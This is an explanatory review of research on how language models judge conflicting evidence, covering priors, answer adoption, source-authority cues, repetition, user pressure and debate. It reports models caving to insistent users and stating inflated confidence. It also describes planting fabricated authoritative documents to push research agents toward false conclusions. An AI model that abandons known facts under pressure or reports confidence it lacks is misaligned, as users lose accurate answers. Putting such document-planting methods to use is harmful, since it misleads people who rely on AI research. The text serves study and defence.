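A model's prior helps it reject a wrong answer only if the prior favours the right one. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to each problem. On 77% to 96% of the problems where they could make the comparison, the model had given this answer a higher prior than the right one. Gemma-4-31B, one of the models that accepted wrong answers least often overall, accepted its own most common mistake 65% of the time and comparable wrong values 6% of the time. A judge is therefore much more likely to be misled by a source that makes the same mistakes it does than by one that makes as many mistakes of other kinds.

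On problems that models almost never solved alone, showing them a wrong value close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they would usually have solved, such values lowered accuracy from 76% to 22% in one comparison and from 100% to 41% in another. The improvement probably comes from the closeness of the numbers, since showing a value also made nearby values more likely, whereas a false name would not hint at the right answer in this way.

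In Kawada and Kellis's formula, a model treats its state after the first message as a new prior and discounts that too, so a second message of equal strength counts for more. Suppose a judge with no preference reads one source for A and then one for B, each with a tilt of 2. After the first, the log-odds in favour of A are 2. A weight of 0.4 reduces them to 0.8, and the second source subtracts 2, leaving odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of B. A Bayesian judge would still be undecided. In the arithmetic tests, later messages did count for more, though the size of the effect varied between models. This is another reason to show a judge every pair of records in both orders, as Schuster and colleagues did.

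A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, which is a mistake if the two sources are independent. The models handled exact repetitions more sensibly, and most largely ignored them.

These results suggest that a completely ignorant model would have an even prior, leaving only the tilt to decide its judgment, but this is an inference. Kawada and Kellis mostly used problems that a model could partly solve, and their main arithmetic measurements come from problems that it solved in 10% to 90% of attempts. They also found that models gave way more on problems they were worse at, even after allowing for the prior probability of the shown answer. This allowance removed only 28% to 56% of the effect of competence. The tilt may therefore grow as knowledge shrinks, which would make an ignorant judge more credulous than the example suggests. Arithmetic also differs from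 factual questions such as when a stranger was born, because a model can try to recalculate a sum but cannot work out the birth date.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model that gives way to a wrong answer may not have noticed the mistake. To test this, Kawada and Kellis used problems that are much easier to check than to solve. Each problem lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver must set each letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold.

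Twelve models were given the same invalid solutions in two tasks. When asked to check the solutions and allowed to write out their working, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When asked to solve the problem with an invalid solution offered as a suggestion, all twelve adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. This held even for solutions that the same model had rejected when checking. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution, although it had rejected all of them in the checking task.

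The high rejection rates call for some caution, because the check with working contained only invalid solutions, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test on single conditions, which included valid and invalid cases, eleven of the models were between 67% and 100% accurate, so most of them could tell valid cases from invalid ones.

It is less clear whether the models could tell that a suggestion was invalid while they were answering. When Kawada and Kellis asked for a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance. A model that answers without working may therefore never have found that the suggestion is invalid. On later physics and biology problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted 45% of the wrong answers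 when its working was short and 21% when it was long. Much of the gap between how well models check a suggestion and how well they avoid using a wrong one may exist because some models don't check unless told to.

On these science problems, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected in a separate check, and usually more than 80%. Rejecting an answer earlier clearly reduced the chance of adopting it on only one type of problem, in which the model compares two strands of DNA letter by letter. These problems also took the least work to check. Models that were better at checking tended to adopt fewer of the answers they had rejected.

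The wording of a question can therefore change the result. Asking "Is this solution valid?" makes a model check the solution, while "Solve this; a colleague suggests the following" may not. A model used strictly as a judge is always asked the first kind of question, so the adoption rates above probably overstate how often it would accept a faulty answer that it is able to check.

### Intervening inside the model

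To find out how a shown answer takes effect, Kawada and Kellis changed the internal activity of some of the models as they ran. When they blocked later parts of the prompt from drawing on the shown number in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the wrong answer fell almost to what it had been without the number. The same kind of block removed 39% to 71% of the number's effect in seven models. Llama's acceptance of the wrong number also fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attributed it to an unrelated problem, so merely mentioning the number did not account for the full effect.

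Other tests concerned a quick check on arithmetic: whether the last digit is right. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, so a calculator that shows 138 fails the check, while one that shows 137 passes despite being wrong. The researchers could tell from a model's internal activity which wrong numbers had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 75% for the small Gemma-4-E4B. They then pushed each model's activity in the direction that separates the two kinds of number. Gemma's acceptance of the shown answer rose from 37% to 53% over the range of the push. Llama's hardly changed, although it represented the distinction at least as clearly.

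Kawada and Kellis conclude that a model can hold the result of a check without using it. For Llama, they base this on finding no effect along one direction, so the model could still use the last digit in some other way.

The researchers also asked Llama whether the shown number was correct, both before and after it answered. Before answering, it called the number correct in 58 of 60 cases. When they replaced part of its internal activity so that it never adopted the number, its judgment before answering stayed the same, but afterwards it called the number incorrect in all 60 cases, compared with 31 without the replacement. The later judgment followed the answer, so it is poor evidence of why the model had accepted or rejected the number.

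These tests are much narrower than the measurements of behaviour. Most used one or two small models and 60 to 200 arithmetic problems, and some of the problems were chosen because the model's answers to them were easy to change. One method of dividing up Llama's activity separated the part that carried the decision from the part linked to what the model says, but another method did not. All the problems were synthetic, and Kawada and Kellis leave open how common the same failures are in real use.

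### Facts that a model knows in isolation

A person who knows a fact usually knows related facts too, a source of resistance that the arithmetic leaves out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether related knowledge makes a model harder to mislead. They used 995 questions that a version of Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the prompt contained misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on the wrong answer, Jacob Palis, accuracy across the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

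Thirty correct answers out of 30 are weaker evidence of certainty than they seem. A model that gives the right answer 99% of the time would get all 30 right on about three questions in four. The first row of the table above shows that a judge with a prior of 99% can still give way to a modest tilt if it discounts its prior heavily. So the formula would predict part of the collapse, although nobody has measured how heavily the model discounts its prior on these questions.

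Xu and colleagues then scored how well a model knew the surroundings of each fact. They wrote an average of almost eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and computed

$$\text{score} = p_0 \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m)^{1/m}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of correct answers to the main question and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the shares for the related ones. If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is √0.36, or 0.6.

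The study compared the highest-scoring third of the facts (the well-connected ones) with the lowest-scoring third (the isolated ones), using only facts that the model had answered correctly every time. Under pressure from other agents in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0 points on the well-connected facts and 25.7 on the isolated ones. The version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 11.3 and 22.6 points, and declined to answer more often on the isolated facts. A training method based on this idea made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle.

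The comparison does not show that related knowledge causes the resistance, because a fact that appears often in the training data may be both connected to more related knowledge and more firmly stored. If related knowledge does help, it could also help a judge that lacks only the disputed fact. Someone who knows a mathematician's career well has reason to doubt a false claim about it, even without knowing the truth. If the person is invented, the judge has no related knowledge to use.

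How often a fact changes also seems to matter, but two studies found opposite effects. Lee and colleagues found that judges accepted a false answer key more readily when the fact changes quickly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages persuaded models less about changeable facts, and that changeability predicted this better than how well known the fact was. Both may be right, because the first study measured how readily judges followed an answer key and the second measured how far models moved towards a contradicting passage.

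### False answers pressed by a user

In other experiments, a user insists on the false answer over several messages. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) started with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly when they were worded two different ways. This left at most 21% of the questions. A simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted the false answer confidently, repeated it and finally appealed to an authority.

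Most of the eight small models that the researchers ran locally switched to the false answer they were shown on most of the questions they had answered correctly. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 96% of cases. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the rate fell with size, from 90% at 2 billion parameters to 55% at 9 billion. On the 78 questions that all three sizes had answered correctly, the rate still fell by 45 points from the smallest model to the largest, so easier questions don't explain the drop.

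How often a model gave way depended heavily on how the contradiction was worded. Two people wrote twelve alternatives to the standard contradiction, and with these the models adopted the answer they were shown less often, by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. A rate measured with a single wording therefore reflects both the model and that wording.

After Llama 3.2 3B gave in, Dutta and colleagues asked it the question again. It gave the right answer in 8% of cases in the same conversation and 89% in a new one. The model could still produce the fact, but something in the earlier exchange kept it from doing so. A small DeepSeek model that had given in almost as often returned to the right answer every time, even in the same conversation. The wording of the last question also differed in these comparisons. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and repeated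 the test on 46 of Llama's failures, it recovered in 16 cases with the full conversation and in 42 with a neutral one.

Asking a model again in a new conversation after it changes its answer can undo valid corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested this method with two models. A program asked the question twice in new conversations and used the answer only if both replies agreed. The number of false answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 cases in which the user's correction was right, the number of right answers also fell, from 163 to none, because the new conversations left out the user's evidence and the models returned to their earlier answers.

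A judge that does not know the subject would do even worse under this rule, because all its evidence comes from the conversation. The main results do not cover such a judge, since Dutta and colleagues tested only facts that each model had known. They show that a model can know the answer and still give way to a user. Whether a model gives way more to a full argument than to bare insistence is a separate question.

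### Training a model when to trust the context

A model can err by rejecting a correct document or by accepting a false one, so it needs to learn when to follow a document. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this ability *situated faithfulness*. They test a model on each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies. A model that follows every document scores about 50%.

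GPT-4o scored 70.8% without any documents, but only 53.9% when it was simply told to use the document. When Huang and colleagues warned it that the document might be wrong and let it compare the document with its own knowledge, its score rose by 24.2 points. Llama-3-8B gained much less from this kind of reasoning, so they trained it. They had it explain why the correct answer was right, then told it that the false answer was right and had it explain that too. Training on these pairs taught it to prefer the explanations of the correct answer. Its average score was 8.9 points higher than with the same reasoning method and no training.

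The average does not show a pattern that matters when a judge doesn't know the subject. The table gives Llama-3-8B's results on the six sets of questions, starting with the set it knew best.

| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Score with plain instruction | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 49.8% | 79.6% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 54.0% | 73.2% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 56.3% | 66.0% |
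| NaturalQA | 42.7% | 49.7% | 56.2% |
| FreshQA | 32.7% | 47.0% | 49.7% |
| ClashEval | 19.3% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

The gain over the plain instruction shrinks from 30 points to almost nothing as the model knows less. Huang and colleagues expected such a limit. They argue that a model can do no better with a false document than with none, so a model that knows nothing can score at most 50%. The limit holds only roughly, since GPT-4o mini once scored 25.3% with false documents and 20.0% without any.

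Training can also make a model distrust documents too much. On FreshQA, it raised Llama's accuracy with false documents from 2.7% to 29.3% but lowered its accuracy with correct ones from 91.3% to 70.0%. The two changes roughly cancel out in a test where half the documents are false. If only one document in ten were false, overall accuracy would fall from 82% to 66%.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied what training does to the balance between prior and evidence when both are known exactly. They trained very small models from scratch on millions of text games. In one of them, a key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed after *k* failures of the key is

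$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The models had learned from games in which the player switched to the hammer 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two, and they did almost the same, switching 22% and 56% of the time. They responded less to each failure when they had rarely seen that kind of obstacle in training, although the evidence here was a failed attempt, not somebody's claim.

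The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for winning. Switching is the better choice only when the probability that the lock has changed exceeds about 44%. The training moved the models towards the better choice both after one failure, when they switched less often than before (10%), and after two, when they switched more often (77%).

This worked only if the models already switched at the right moment fairly often. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used models of at most 85 million parameters, far smaller than any in ordinary use. If larger models learn the same way, one that almost never questions a document would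 be hard to teach by rewarding right answers alone, and rewarding it on documents that are usually correct could make it question them less.

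## Which signs of authority persuade a model

How much an answer sways a model depends partly on where the answer seems to come from. When a model doesn't know the subject, a sign of the source, such as the name of a registry or the layout of a scientific paper, may be the only difference it can use to choose between two answers. Such a model judges well only if the signs that persuade it tend to accompany true answers.

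A cue's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears with true claims divided by how often it appears with false ones. Suppose 60% of the true claims on some subject come with a scientific reference and only 20% of the false ones do. A reference should then triple the odds that a claim is true. Most experiments on source cues measure how much a cue changes a model's judgment, and few can measure whether the cue is more common among true claims.

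### Relevance and style

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had five models answer disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, using text from real web pages. Each time, the model saw one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and was told to use only those two. The researchers paired each paragraph with each opposing paragraph in both orders. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supports. For example, a paragraph with six opponents appears in twelve pairings, and if the model sides with it in nine, its win rate is 75%.

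A paragraph's similarity in meaning to the question predicted its win rate well for every model except GPT-4, but its reading level and range of vocabulary did not. Wan and colleagues also had a model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or more technical language generally raised the win rate no more than adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, and sometimes lowered it. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

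Relevance helps a reader choose which pages to open, but it doesn't show which of two relevant pages is right. Anyone can add an opening sentence to a false page to make it look relevant. The experiment couldn't measure how often the models were right, because people disagree about the answers. Some of the paragraphs also didn't contradict each other. When the question was whether Africa has coral snakes, one paragraph was about Old World species and the other was about snakes in the southern United States.

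The experiment also did not test whether it matters who makes a claim. Wan and colleagues left out each page's web address, date and headings, so the text was a model's only information about the source. The models were all from 2023, and their training data probably included a good deal about aspartame, though they had instructions to ignore it.

### A ranking of invented sources

Schuster and colleagues did name their sources. They changed one detail at a time in the records of 373 invented entities, including people like Sarah Kim, buildings, events and products, to produce 7,440 conflicting pairs. The model had to choose between the two values in each pair. Both records appeared as plain tables, so writing style could not affect the choice.

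They asked each question with and without the sources and took the difference:

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{records with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{records without sources})$$

Suppose a model gives the date in record A a probability of 50% when neither record names a source. If the probability rises to 62% when record A comes from a registry and record B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any effect of the dates themselves.

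All 13 models favoured a record with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both records had sources, models typically favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals, whether social media users or people identified only by name. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles made only a small difference.

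The size of a preference matters as well as its direction. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency by 29.6 points over no source, but by only 3.4 points over a social media user. Under the reliabilities assumed for Sarah Kim's sources, 80% for the registry and 60% for the user, a model should prefer the registry by 30 points over no source and by 23 points over the user. If those figures are at all realistic, Gemma gave the agency about the right weight but treated a social media user as almost as reliable as the agency.

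Like any test on invented subjects, the experiment cannot show whether this ranking would lead a judge to the truth.

A model's stated opinion of a source also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of contrast. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and contrast, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices between records and was significantly stronger. In 38 it went significantly the other way. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, and found that the ratings had little to do with the paragraph's win rate.

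### Declining when two sources conflict

Schuster and colleagues then added a third option, "Can't be answered". Without sources, a careful judge should put nearly all its probability on this option. The table gives the average probability that six of the models put on it.

| Model | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
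| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |

Only Qwen2.5 32B put more than half of its probability on declining when it had no sources. Naming the sources gives a judge some reason to choose, so the probability of declining should fall in the second column. It fell clearly for two models and rose by about ten points for two others. Size doesn't explain the differences, since OLMo-2 32B almost never declined and Qwen2.5 14B often did. Eleven of the 13 models kept the same order of sources when they could decline, so the ranking isn't just a result of forcing them to choose.

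### The same record twice

The preference for institutions disappeared when a model saw the rival record twice. Schuster and colleagues set one record from a government agency against a conflicting record from social media, and tried three ways of strengthening the social media side. They measured how far each moved the average preference:

- two different users, each with their own copy of the table: 33.9 points;
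- one user, whose table appeared twice: 30.0 points;
- two different users, named together above a single table: 6.2 points.

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models favoured the social media record. In the third, they continued to favour the agency.

With the reliabilities assumed for Sarah Kim, a second independent user would lower the odds on the registry's date from 2.67 to 1.78, and its probability from 73% to 64%, a shift of 9 points. The 6-point shift for two names over one table is therefore about right. A user who posts the same table twice provides no new evidence, so the 30-point shift for a repeated table is almost entirely a mistake. Naming a second user above the second copy added only about 4 points to the effect of repeating the table.

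Most models even favoured an unsourced record that appeared twice over a sourced record that appeared once. People make a similar mistake. A statement seems more accurate to them when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, by contrast, exact repetitions had little effect on most models. Repetition may have more effect when the model cannot work out the answer itself, but nobody has compared the two cases directly.

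Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This moved the models' preferences back towards the agency, but in most cases it did not restore the original order.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B and trained a copy of it to respond to a repeated record as the original model responded to a single one. The copy's training penalty was

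$$0.2 \times D(\text{original, single} \parallel \text{copy, single}) + 0.8 \times D(\text{original, single} \parallel \text{copy, repeated})$$

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original when nothing is repeated. The second penalises it when a repeated table changes its choice. The examples used 12 invented entities with newspapers and named individuals as sources, and the test used 361 other entities with government agencies and social media users.

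The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider the sources. When a government agency competed with an unsourced record, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the agency competed with social media users instead, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

The method makes a model more consistent but doesn't teach it which sources deserve trust. A copy of a model that ranked social media above registries would learn to keep that ranking. Schuster and colleagues trained only one small model, and they point out that removing duplicate records would have solved the problem in their test. Removing duplicates is harder on the web, where the same claim reappears in different words and a program can't easily tell repetition from independent confirmation.

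All the models in the study also had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A model that can list which sources support which date before it answers may notice that two tables have the same author.

### False documents for research agents

Research agents search the web repeatedly, take notes and write a long report, so they can look for other evidence when a source seems doubtful. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. For each of 100 research tasks, a model made up a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. Each document named an institution of high, medium or low authority as its source and took the form of a paper, news article, blog or social media post. The researchers kept 5,933 of these documents and placed some among the material available to the agents.

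The *false-conclusion adoption rate* is the percentage of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. A report that only mentions, quotes or refutes the conclusion doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro classified the reports, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with human readers 99.7% of the time.

Without these documents, the agents never reached the false conclusion in their reports. With one document, they reached it in 54.7% of reports on average, across six combinations of two open-source agent programs with three models. The table shows the results with three documents, and those for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

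| Claimed authority and format | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Both cues worked on both kinds of system. Replacing a paper with a post made a bigger difference to the open-source agents than replacing a high-authority institution with a low-authority one. For Gemini, the institution mattered more. Blogs were more persuasive than news articles, contrary to the order Schuster and colleagues found, but the blogs in this comparison carried the name of a high-authority institution.

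These names had no reputation, so an agent could judge them only by how they sounded. In a pilot run, one model proposed the "Institute for Advanced Fiscal Studies" for the high level and the "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" for the low one. Because every planted document was false, neither the name nor the format could help an agent identify the truth in this test. An agent that trusted papers more than posts was still following a rule that may work well on the ordinary web.

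The agents could search for real evidence, and the models behind them probably knew something about many of the topics, so they were not entirely ignorant. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often the agents would have reached the true conclusion without the false documents, but they did test whether the models could recognise the documents as false. They kept a document only if five models with search tools, including the three that ran the open-source agents, all classified it as misleading. The agents still adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of their reports when the documents looked like papers from high-authority institutions. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking an answer and using it.

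Timing made the largest difference. The rate was 40.5% when the false documents arrived before the research began and 44.2% when they arrived during it, but 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that still has searches to do may find better sources. Adding more documents mattered less. In the open-source agents, five documents produced a rate of 58.3%, hardly higher than the rate with one. But Gemini's rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

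Zhu and colleagues also tried to protect one of the agent programs. They told it to treat information as unverified until it found independent support, had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, or did both. The rates for the three models were between 60% and 76% without protection and between 15% and 62% with both measures. One model did worse with both measures than with either alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

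Some of the adopted conclusions may be less clearly false than others. For example, one pilot document predicts that trusts will be the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry, which nobody can yet rule out. Zhu and colleagues report that they checked all their false conclusions against authoritative sources, which should have removed the least clearly false ones.

### Stronger sources and higher confidence

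Besides accepting or rejecting a conclusion, a judge can say how sure it is. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with a passage that contained the right answer. Each passage had a stronger and a weaker version. In one comparison, the stronger version came from a reputable source and the weaker one from an anonymous post or a private individual. Other comparisons varied how detailed or recent the evidence was, and whether it came from an experiment or a witness.

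Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger versions. Their accuracy also rose when the evidence was more recent or came from an experiment, but it fell when the source was more reputable or the passage more detailed, even though the models were more confident.

Even without a passage, the models already knew many of the answers. GPT-3.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 73%. The confidence that the models stated as a figure rose with the strength of the source, but the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers did not reliably do so. When a model says it is "95% sure", the figure may therefore reflect an impressive name in the source.

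In a related test, the passage gave the right answer but presented it as a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly with these passages, about as many as with a proper explanation (84.1%). Its stated confidence averaged 83.5% with the guesses and 94.3% with the explanations, but it used the answers either way. This didn't hurt its accuracy because the guesses in the test were always right, but a judge that accepts wrong guesses as readily will make many mistakes.

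### An invented eye disease

In 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They wrote two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that other scientists have not yet reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how chatbots responded, drawing on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in Nature. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had only described discoloured eyelids.

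The team had made the hoax easy to spot. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), is laid out like a clinical trial, with a control group, p-values and an ethics section. But it describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". All four authors are also invented, and the first one's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

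Other clues require some knowledge, but not of the disease itself. The trial's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Its skin types run from B to Z, although the real scale has six types with Roman numerals. Osmanovic Thunström chose the name as a clue for doctors, because "mania" is a psychiatric term and no eye disease would be called a mania. A model with general knowledge of physics and medicine could have noticed any of these clues by reading the paper critically.

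It is less clear that the scientific format fooled the chatbots. Fanpage.it's *Il caso della bixonimania* dates the blog posts to 15 March 2024 and the preprints to a little over a month later. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's best-known answer to 13 April. If these dates are right, only the blog posts existed when Copilot answered.

The dates also suggest that the chatbots found the claim through web search. Developers need months to train and release a model, so a chatbot that described the disease four weeks after its invention almost certainly got the information from search results. Copilot, part of Microsoft's search engine Bing, ordinarily finds recent information this way. The other answers from that April probably came from search results too, although Osmanovic Thunström had wanted to show her students how text from the web gets into a model's training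 data.

When a judge finds a claim through search, it can see that the claim comes from a blog or an unreviewed paper. If the judge learned the claim in training instead, the claim affects its prior, and the judge may no longer be able to tell where it came from. Deleting the page removes the claim from search results but not from a model that has already learned it. The simplest way to tell whether a model learned a claim or found it through search would be to turn off the search tool and ask again. That test no longer works well for bixonimania, because the disease now has its own Wikipedia page and newer models may have learned that it is a hoax.

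The companies replied that the answers came from older systems. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, OpenAI said its current models give safer and more accurate health information, and Google said its tools encourage users to check sensitive information with professionals. Neither reply covers how a current model would treat an invented disease that nobody has yet exposed.

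The preprints also fooled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, reports that three researchers in India cited them in a paper for the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which later retracted it. The preprint server withdrew the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, and gave fabricated content as the reason.

The case shows that a chatbot can describe a nonexistent disease as real, but not how often this happens or which cue is responsible. To identify the cue, the team would have needed a second invented disease that appeared only in casual posts. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues have studied the effect of format more systematically. Omar says models are more likely to repeat and elaborate on false medical information when it looks like a doctor's writing or a medical study than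 when it looks like a social media post. Zhu and colleagues found the same difference between papers and posts.

### Whether a judge should trust institutions

Goldman counts credentials among his five kinds of evidence, so a novice who trusts the registry over the social media user isn't foolish. Schuster and colleagues also consider trust in institutions generally good, but they add that companies can lobby or capture an institution, and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible about their own situation than institutions are. The right ranking also depends on the subject, and an individual can deserve more trust than a newspaper. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

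The objection is that a language model sees only the institution's name, which anyone can write. Suppose a tenth of the records that carry the registry's name are forgeries, and that forged records are always wrong. A record with that name is then right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time instead of 80%. If it disagrees with a user who is right 60% of the time, the odds in favor of the record's date fall from 2.67 to 1.71, which lowers the probability that it is correct from 73% to 63%. If a quarter of the records are forgeries, a record with the registry's name is right 60% of the time, the same as the user, and the judge has no basis for choosing. If the share is higher, the judge should side with the user.

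The more models rely on a registry's name, the more likely forgers are to put it above a false table, which makes the name weaker evidence that a table is genuine.

A judge can guard against a false label if it can tell who supplied it. A page's author can type any name into the text, but cannot simply change the site address that a search program reports. Even a correct address doesn't show that the page is reliable. The bixonimania papers were on a genuine preprint server, so checking the address would have shown only that somebody had uploaded them. Osmanovic Thunström herself compares preprints to tabloids, "because anything can end up there".

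A genuine source may also have a reason to mislead. In one of the paragraphs on aspartame that Wan and colleagues collected, the head of the International Sweeteners Association dismisses a review of the sweetener as unscientific. A trade association would probably defend its product whether or not it was safe, so its defence is very weak evidence of safety. Wan and colleagues did not test whether models discount claims from such sources. Schuster and colleagues could not test this either, because neither a registry nor a social media user gains anything from a false date of birth. Models may also be biased in choosing sources. Schuster and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2025) in which political bias strongly influenced which news articles models chose to cite.

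Models presumably learned their ranking from people's opinions in the training text, as Schuster and colleagues suggest. These opinions can give the right order without giving a model the 80% and the 60% that it needs for Bayes' rule. One way to supply these figures is to attach a credibility rating to each document and train the model to use it, as Pan and colleagues did in 2024, but somebody still has to produce the ratings.

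The other way is to let the judge estimate them from a track record, the evidence that Goldman values most. Suppose the judge starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely, then learns that a source was right in 8 of 10 earlier cases. The chance that the source is right next time is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. Those ten cases justify odds of 3 to 1, even if the judge knows nothing about the source's name or standing. But the judge must be able to check the cases or get them from someone other than the source, because a forger can make up a track record as easily as a registry.

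## Whether false arguments persuade a model as well as true ones

Often a prompt contains only arguments, with no source whose track record is known and no text that settles the question. An argument can then help a model that doesn't know the subject only if it would have been less convincing in defence of a false answer.

Suppose one advocate defends the true answer half the time and the false answer the other half. If the judge accepts the true answer with probability *t* and the false one with probability *f*, its share of correct verdicts is

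$$\frac{t + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

If half the answers are true, a judge that accepts 80% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If it accepts only 60% of the false ones, it is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates, but many experiments on persuasion measure only one of them.

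### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) set true arguments against false ones on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer in neutral terms. Another copy defended a wrong answer, with instructions to be forceful and emotional and never to admit doubt. A third copy read both arguments, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. When the question was whether sharks can get cancer, the false side answered "Absolutely not" and claimed that sharks have a unique immune system.

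The *persuasion override rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that confident mistakes count for more:

$$\text{weighted rate} = \frac{\text{sum of the confidences in wrong verdicts}}{\text{sum of the confidences in all verdicts}}$$

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the first is wrong. The unweighted error rate is 25%, but weighting by confidence raises it to 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%. If only the last verdict is wrong, the weighted rate is 0.4/2.4, or about 17%. The researchers calculated confidence by multiplying the judge's rating by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

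Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as judges, and all of them sometimes picked false answers, often with high confidence. For most of the models, the rate of false choices, weighted by confidence, was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers contain too little detail to tell truth from falsehood, while longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. The judges were usually more confident when they were right, but Phi-4 often reported high confidence in its mistakes too.

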